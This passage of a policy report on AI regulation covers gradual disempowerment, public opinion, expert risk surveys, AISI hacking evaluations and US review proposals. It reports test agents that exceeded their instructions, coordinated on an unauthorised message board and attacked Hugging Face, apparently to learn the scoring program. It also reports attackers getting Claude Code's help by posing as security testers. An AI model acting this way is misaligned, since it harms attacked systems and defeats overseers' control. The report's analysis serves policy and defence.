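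*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, reaches a related conclusion: humanity could permanently lose its influence even without a final shock, an accident, a crime or a hostile machine. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI can increasingly do that work, and competition pushes each firm and government to let it, even if none of them wants the overall result. People then lose their leverage. Saeri and colleagues, who take up the same reasoning, list strikes, consumer choice and voting among the checks that might weaken.

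If this argument is right, losing power would be worse for people than losing income in mass unemployment. Even if a government replaced every lost wage, people would have less power than before, because they would depend on a payment they couldn't force it to make.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests the reply that gradual harm gives warning and leaves time to respond. The disagreement is then about whether societies would keep the ability to respond as the harm builds. Kulveit and his co-authors think that ability is one of the things being lost. Neither side has much direct evidence, since the early stages would look like ordinary automation, which societies have managed before. Sensible things to watch would be labour's share of national income, the share of tax revenue from wages, and the success of strikes.

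Accumulative risk is a good reason for governments to monitor the whole economy, and perhaps to change tax and competition law. It is a much weaker reason for a frontier law requiring each developer to prevent the harm, because no single developer controls how the harm builds up, and if a government halted one model, its customers would mostly switch to a competitor.

### What only developers know

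Developers have records of how people use their models, which labour ministries and privacy regulators lack. These records can show which tasks people give the models, how often someone tries to write malware, and how much personal information users type in. Governments need such facts to make policy, but companies have little reason to publish the unflattering ones, so a law should require developers to report them. The complaint by Bommasani and colleagues about thin disclosure supports this argument.

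Developers' records are incomplete. A developer can see that someone at an insurance company drafted 400 letters with its model, but not that the company later dismissed two clerks. Payroll and benefit records show such dismissals, and governments already hold many of these records. A good study of jobs would need both kinds of records.

Reporting can also conflict with privacy. Conversation logs contain a lot of personal information, and a ministry that collected them in detail to study employment would create the kind of database that privacy regulators worry about. Collecting only totals by occupation and task would avoid most of the problem but provide less detail.

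### Public trust

Campaigners have long argued that safety policy loses public support when it ignores present harm. When the UK held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, critics organised a rival People's Summit. In The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), the campaign group's executive director, Clara Maguire, complained that the official event ignored existing damage to democracy, privacy and the economy. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, the American research group's leaders say campaigners must connect AI with people's material lives.

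*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) develops the point into an argument about political power. Politicians in democracies respond to the public, but warnings of extinction do little to engage the public, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential change hard to grasp, and see no role for themselves in a story where everybody dies. Everyday harms don't have these disadvantages, so a policy that addresses them should have voters to defend it when companies lobby against it, which a policy about extinction alone may lack.

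Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested part of this in March 2026. It registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harm that was already happening and on harm to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

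Random assignment is a strength of the trial, since differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect who happened to read what. But the trial covers only one country at one time, and signing takes little effort. The ranking may also change with the news. Participants wrote much more angrily about child safety at the height of a scandal over the chatbot Grok producing fake nude images. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for message tests, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the organisation's recent funders. Because environmental harm ranked first, that funding is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trial, though it doesn't discredit the result.

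The trial's results are also hard to use in deciding what a law should cover. Data centres' water and electricity use came first in people's willingness to act, with job losses well behind and extinction last, and almost nobody proposes a frontier law with those priorities. The researchers measured what gets people to act, which is useful to a campaign organiser but is little help in judging how large a harm is or who could prevent it. People may also rank the harms differently when judging how dangerous they are. Transformer reports that in other research by the same organisation, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

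British polls suggest that people worry about present and future harm at the same time:

- In a survey by King's College London that ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.
- In June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 42% of 2,055 adults said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.
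- In an Opinium poll that September, almost one in four said warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop, as LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports.

The last result suggests that warnings of extinction do affect people, but people who use a chatbot less won't necessarily put pressure on a member of parliament.

Campaigners sometimes argue that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harm.

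Some people who want strong safety policy oppose seeking mass support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns advocates that they can't control the forces they are mobilising. People who join because they are angry about a data centre may have no interest in testing models for pathogen risks. At a London protest in February 2026, where Transformer put attendance at about 300, speakers and marchers worried about extinction, stolen artwork, jobs, children and corporate power. They shared a demand to slow AI down, which concerns the pace of AI more than the content of any law.

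On balance, the argument from trust supports visible action by some part of government on present harm. A worried clerk won't much mind whether the help comes from a frontier law or an employment law.

### Present harm, rare catastrophes and what experts expect

Kolt argues that legislators have a duty to address both present harms and "algorithmic black swans", which are very damaging events that are hard to predict. Legislators are already responsible for fairness, privacy and accountability. Markets won't prevent black swans, because developers compete on performance and don't pay for harm spread across society. People, including lawmakers, also tend to ignore risks they can't easily quantify, so lawmakers have to make a deliberate effort to cover both kinds of harm.

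Kolt thought regulators in the United States and Europe were concentrating on immediate harm and neglecting catastrophe. Frontier laws such as California's SB 53 now do nearly the opposite. His argument can therefore support a wider scope today, but it doesn't require a single wide law. He recommends varied strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and several laws enforced by several agencies fit that recommendation better than a single law. He also wants regulators to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits.

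Kolt's duty doesn't specify how to divide the effort. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy or democracy.

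The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks, which formed one category, at 21% if organisations carried on as they were and 12% with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. With those countermeasures, inequality and unemployment, also a single category, stood at 11%. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. Loss of privacy was not among them, but like every other risk it stayed above 5%.

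The scale behind these figures is a reason for caution in using them to argue that frontier policy should treat unemployment as seriously as weapons. The two million office workers in the earlier example would lose more than $100 billion in pay, so an expert who counts lost pay as financial loss could call that catastrophic although nobody has died. The American economy produces $100 billion in little more than a day. An attack that kills a million people gets the same label, so two risks can have similar percentages and very different worst cases. Saeri and colleagues also identify a possible bias in the other direction, since people may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic but gradual change in society.

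The percentages are probably too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people assessed some categories. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, though a difference of one place means little.

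The panel also rated, from one to five, how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models typically scored four or five on nearly all 24 risks, as did governments and regulators. Supporters of a wide scope could cite this as expert backing for broad duties on developers. But the question combined what an organisation ought to do, what it can do and how far it causes the harm, so a high score for unemployment might mean only that developers build the product. The researchers also didn't ask which countermeasures would work, which a legislator needs to know before imposing a duty.

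### Four tests for including a harm

These arguments yield four tests, and each settles a different part of the decision.

**Severity** determines how much cost a government can justify. Estimates of severity should include the total harm to everyone affected, including small losses spread across many people, and plausible worst cases as well as the average.

When the law should act depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If money or repair can restore most of what people lose, the law can impose a remedy once there is evidence. Otherwise, it needs to require safeguards before a model is released.

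A developer should carry a duty only if it can do something that changes the outcome, such as blocking a use, fixing a fault or handing over information.

Whether a duty belongs in a frontier law depends on whether another institution can act instead. To do so, that institution needs legal power, competent staff and enough time. If it lacks only staff, hiring more is usually cheaper than adding the duty to a frontier law.

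The three invented events used earlier to compare the legal definitions give different results.

| Test | Malware in several hundred hospitals | Two million office jobs lost | Ten million accounts linked to real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | $1.2 billion in losses, and a threat to many lives | $120 billion a year in lost pay | Minor for some people, dangerous for others |
| Reversibility | Hospitals can restore systems but not lives | Benefits can replace income; careers and bargaining power are harder to restore | Nobody can make the names secret again |
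| Can the developer act? | Yes, through testing, safeguards and blocked accounts | Barely on the layoffs; it can report how customers use its models | Partly, through testing and refusals |
| Can another institution act? | Police and hospital security teams can, but not on the model itself | Labour ministries and tax authorities can support the workers | Privacy regulators can, where they exist, and mostly afterwards |

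The hospital attack justifies giving developers duties before release. The job losses cost much more, but a developer could do little about them beyond reporting, and the main remedies lie with governments. The linked accounts are the hardest case to classify. The harm is permanent and existing regulators would mostly act too late, which favours prevention. But a developer's refusals would protect nobody if the man with the grudge could download a free model that links accounts equally well.

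## How AI changes cyberattack and defence

The case for requiring frontier developers to prevent cyberattacks depends on what their models add, because criminals and spies were already breaking into computers successfully without AI. So far AI has mostly made known methods faster and cheaper, but since spring 2026 the best models have also completed long attacks by themselves in tests.

### Finding, exploiting and patching a flaw

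Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to gain access through it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and building exploits as separate skills, because a model can improve a lot at one without improving much at the other.

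Defenders look for the same flaws. When a software maker finds one, it writes a correction, called a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install. Security engineers call a flaw a "zero-day" if attackers can use it before a patch exists, but many attacks use flaws whose patches have been public for weeks. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes Google's threat-intelligence group as saying that attackers now use language models to automate that comparison.

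The faster attackers build an exploit, the more systems are still unpatched when they finish. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. After t days, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−t/30). If attackers take 20 days to build an exploit, 63% of systems are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that to two days, 95% are. The table also shows results for two faster patching rates.

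| Time in which half the remaining systems get the patch | Still open if the exploit arrives on day 20 | Still open if it arrives on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 95% |
| 7 days | 14% | 82% |
| 12 hours | Almost none | 6% |

A seven-day half-life protects very well against a slow attacker but poorly against a fast one. Owners would need a three-day half-life just to get back to 63% against a two-day exploit. The bottom row shows why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in December 2026 to patch within hours, not days (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

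These half-lives are assumptions, and the smooth curve makes the defenders' position look better than it is. Some machines never get a patch, because the maker has gone out of business or nobody remembers that the machine exists. If these are 10% of all machines, the share still vulnerable never falls below 10%, however quickly the rest are patched.

### What AI speeds up

AI models can search code for flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a model to build exploits, and a defender can do the same to confirm that a suspected flaw is real before spending time on it. A model can also draft the patch, but installing it is harder to speed up. A hospital, for example, has to check that the new version doesn't break its equipment and then find a time to restart that equipment.

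Responding to an intruder has a similar bottleneck. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* reports that, according to the FBI, some recent attackers took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

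Roth also thinks AI changes whom attackers target. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else mostly faced crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can also use them to study a small firm's home-made applications and forgotten web pages, so obscurity no longer offers much protection.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the likelihood that each succeeds, and the damage a success does. AI could raise any of the three, but the evidence from real attacks is clearest for the number of attempts. Many attackers now use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan steps, read the results and adapt. CISA, the US government's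 cybersecurity agency, says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these programs let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target.

An increase in ordinary attacks can still do enormous damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), including spending on defence. If costs rose in proportion, 10% more attacks would add about $50 billion a year. But all of those attacks might fall short of the $1 billion of damage in a single incident that the FRONTIER Act's definition requires.

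### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of what models can do without human help. In one series, it gives models self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and compares their success with the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

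In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Tasks get almost three times longer in a year at the slower rate and almost six times longer at the faster one. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

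The 4.7-month estimate relies on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply 4.2 months. A bigger problem is that the test is nearly too easy for the models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Without this limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length.

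These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

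A model must be very reliable at every step to finish a long attack. Anterola and colleagues multiply the phases' probabilities of success, because an attack fails if any necessary phase fails. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. Real attempts allow retries, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement per step can turn a model that nearly always gets stuck into one that often finishes.

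Nobody defended this network, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had. The run counts for Zero Energy are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

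| AISI's simulated network | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that ran to completion |
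| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A criminal gang could easily afford either run if it could get the model without its safeguards.

That condition matters, because AISI had switched the safeguards off. The simulated network also differed from a real one. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in.

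Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. Many real networks are probably less secure than the simulated one.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, gives another reason for caution about defended networks. Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion exercises, almost the same as the 51% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. The newer model may therefore be much better at breaking in but hardly better at hiding, a difference that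 a simulation without defenders can't show.

AISI's results could also understate what the models can do. The institute calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it did not test how much the models could help a skilled human attacker.

### Attacks by people and attacks by agents

The term "AI cyberattack" covers two different problems, a person using a model to attack somebody and an AI agent attacking a system that nobody told it to attack. Refusing suspicious requests and closing accounts can help with misuse by people, but do little about an agent that exceeds its instructions during the developer's own tests.

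The best-known early case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The details come from Anthropic, which makes the tool that was misused. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers got the model to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. It also said that some of the login details Claude reported obtaining didn't work.

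The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, though the weaknesses they exploit are not new. In one American case, according to an FBI statement quoted by The Blaze, attackers used a framework called ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise, a software supplier, in October 2026. They then tried to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

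The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 belongs to the other category. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

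OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack. OpenAI says the attack did not involve its most capable model, Astra, which was then unreleased.

Some attacks are hard for outsiders to put in either category. In late November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, to take online services down. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it AI-enabled because of its "speed and nature" but did not say whether people or an agent had carried it out (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government published no evidence for the claim. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since ordinary automated tools are also fast.

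### Whether the alarm over Claude Mythos was justified

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability when it announced the model in April 2026. A developer has some commercial interest in saying that its product is dangerously capable. Sceptics also pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe, and that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. On AISI's expert-level exercises, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder describes as within the margin of error.

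Epoch AI checked the claim against the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the tests on which the two models tied used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

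The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model so that they could secure their software. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

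The experience of the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, provides some support for this. They had reportedly used several AI tools before trying Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, this is only one project, and such well-checked code may have had few flaws left to find.

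Epoch AI concluded that the gain in building exploits was real but the gain in finding flaws was uncertain. The absence of a catastrophe was never very strong evidence for the sceptics, because safeguards or attackers' slowness to adopt a new tool could also explain it. The results on Zero Energy have since weakened the sceptics' case further, though they come from OpenAI's later models and don't show whether Anthropic exaggerated in April.

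### Which side gains more

People who expect defenders to gain more in the long run point out that a software maker has the full source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can protect every customer by fixing a flaw once. If the maker searches as thoroughly as any attacker could, attackers should find little new. AI greatly reduces the work of searching thoroughly. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using models to check a copy of its own research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

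Defenders gain most if they get the best models first. Haigh said that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the frontier, and he expected some to be as capable as Astra during 2027. If defenders found a flaw and published a patch at the start of that lag, and half of the remaining unpatched systems were patched every 30 days, about 6% of the affected systems would still be vulnerable after four months and under 2% after six. This is one argument for restricting access to the most cyber-capable models when they are first released, as developers now do.

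But a head start helps only with flaws that defenders find and fix in time, and only on systems whose owners install the patch. Programmers also keep adding new flaws as they write new code. Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Many attackers get in with a stolen password or a convincing email, which no patch can prevent. Finding flaws faster can even overwhelm the people who fix them, especially volunteers, if many of the reports are false alarms. Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms may therefore help defenders more than any extra flaws it finds.

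The balance between attack and defence probably differs between organisations. A large software company can run the best models on its own code every night and send out fixes automatically, so it may well end up safer. A small hospital with a 15-year-old scanner that nobody can update gets little benefit from these tools, and now has to worry about attackers who would once have ignored it.

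## Cybersecurity policy for developers and defenders

Rules for AI developers can delay attackers' access to a capable model, but someone still has to replace or isolate a hospital's 15-year-old scanner, and someone has to pay for that. American lawmakers have written detailed bills about developers, while most of the new ideas for helping defenders are only a sentence or two long. The European Union already has a law on insecure products.

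### Capability thresholds

Most developers' safety frameworks include a threshold for hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the developers themselves, describes two common thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model reaches one if it could greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it could carry out a whole attack without human help.

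Companies word these thresholds very differently. Amazon asks whether a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's is an automated break-in to a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as being fully patched. Google DeepMind's refers to additional harm "at severe scale" without giving a figure.

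The same test result could therefore trigger safeguards at one company and not at another. AISI's Zero Energy network had strong security controls but nobody to respond to alarms, so Meta could reasonably argue that the network does or doesn't follow best practice. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have no agreed meaning for "significant" help or "state of the art" security. Each developer uses its own judgement, which affects when it can start selling the model.

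Most thresholds also concern unskilled attackers. They barely cover skilled government hackers, who could do the most damage with a better tool, and they don't specify whether to add up the harm from thousands of novices who each do a little. Meta's threshold for widespread economic damage through fraud and scams comes closest to covering ordinary cybercrime.

### Staged access

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can give it to vetted users first. Anthropic did this with the entire Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, while OpenAI restricted only one ability of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities.

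Anthropic's method is harder to get around, because an attacker first needs an account that few people have. But it also keeps everyone else from using a model that is useful for much besides hacking. OpenAI's method avoids that problem, but its model must reliably refuse harmful requests while serving millions of users, some of whom will pretend to be security testers, as the spies who misused Claude Code did.

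No law requires staged access. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that promises restrictions in its safety framework must keep that promise, but it can rewrite the framework. Nobody has set common rules on who qualifies for early access, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, or when the restrictions end.

The main objection is that early access to the model goes to large organisations and leaves small ones behind. How much this matters depends on who has to fix the flaws. If a flaw is in widely used software, its maker can use the model to find it and then send a patch to every customer, including the smallest. A rural hospital with no security engineer would gain little from its own account. Makers of widely used software are therefore the best candidates for early access.

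But the hospital still has to install the patch. By the British estimate, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the frontier. A five-month head start is nearly enough for an organisation that patches half of its remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, but one that takes 180 days to patch half would still have 56% of them unpatched when attackers caught up. Staged access therefore mostly protects organisations that already patch quickly, and slower ones need practical help during those months.

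Volunteers are harder to include. They maintain much of the software inside commercial products, possibly from countries that an American developer is reluctant to approve. Vetting them also means checking their identity and recording what they do, which creates privacy problems.

### Voluntary review by the US government

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gives the government a part in these decisions. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public might not get the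 model until much later, because the 30 days only cover the period before the partners get access.

The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

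The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the detailed framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use in testing or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Groups on the left and right want the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the rules and that most open-source developers have not. There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but it doesn't apply to the timetable, the confidentiality rules or the criteria for choosing partners.

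A second government body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments but lacked a permanent legal basis. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would write CAISI into law. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate frontier systems.

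In September, six companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to use an outside auditor and to ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways. That wording covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which the June order hardly addresses. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a common auditor, so each company could hire a different auditor to check different things.

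### Compulsory review by the NSA

On the day of the June order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that it "lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that his American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. He announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to the same report.

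| | Executive order, June 2026 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to take part? | No | Yes, for covered models |
| What does the government get? | Access to the model | Access, plus information on training, safety tests and release plans |
| Which abilities does it examine? | Hacking | Hacking, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| How long does it have? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30 days before release, with one possible extension of 30 days |
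| What happens afterwards? | The developer decides | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| What if the government is late? | The developer can go ahead | The developer can go ahead |

The bill also covers releases after a substantial modification. It leaves the Commerce Department to define a covered model in regulations, so nobody yet knows how many models it would cover. If five companies each released six covered versions a year, the NSA would have to conduct 30 reviews. Two or three would be in progress at any time, or about five if every review needed the extension. CAISI's record suggests this number is manageable, though it doesn't indicate how thorough the reviews would be.

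The deadline stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It would also let dangerous models through if the agency were understaffed, especially when several companies released models in the same month. Congress could reduce that risk by funding the reviewers in the same bill.

Supporters of compulsory review argue that the company that declines a voluntary review may be the one whose model most needs it, and that a company that takes part today can stop when a rival gets ahead. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. His point is more persuasive for hacking than for most other risks, because the NSA knows about foreign governments' methods that a private laboratory can't study.

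Critics can argue that the tests are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Thirty days is also far too short to develop new tests, though it is plenty of time to run existing ones. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, but a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours.

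Political misuse is a more serious worry. CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Washington Post*, says White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, but the conditions it proposes are sensible. Any agency with blocking powers should hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers should have access to a fast court review.

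The difference between voluntary and compulsory review may also be smaller than it looks. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, suggests that companies could find it almost unavoidable to take part, given the risk of national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This report is from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, officials used a compulsory power in the same month that the White House promised a voluntary system.

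Some proposals are stricter than Gottheimer's. According to the text on Congress.wiki, Senate bill S.2938 would ban the release of an advanced system unless its developer complied with a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

Any review before release can also shorten the defenders' head start. If open-weight developers catch up five months after a model is finished, a 60-day review leaves defenders three months. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every 30 days, about 12% of the affected systems would still be vulnerable after three months, compared with about 3% after five. The loss would be smaller if open-weight developers learn mainly by copying a released model's answers, because a delay would slow them too. A simple fix is to let vetted software makers start work while the NSA is still testing. The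 June order has them wait until the government has finished, and a law that made review compulsory could repeat that mistake if it counted giving a model to partners as "release".

On balance, requiring companies to submit their models, with a firm deadline, seems better than relying on their goodwill, at least for hacking. Until the tests improve, there is a weaker case for letting the NSA's recommendations decide whether a model goes on sale.

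### Reporting incidents and shutting models down

The usefulness of a reporting deadline depends on the developer's monitoring. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Counted from that conclusion, a 72-hour deadline like the FRONTIER Act's would have required a report by 23 July, and Anthropic's 15-day deadline would have required one by 4 August. By either date, Hugging Face would have known about the attack for at least a week. Anthropic's reporting period starts earlier if the developer has facts that should lead it to suspect an incident, so a company would not gain time by ignoring its logs.

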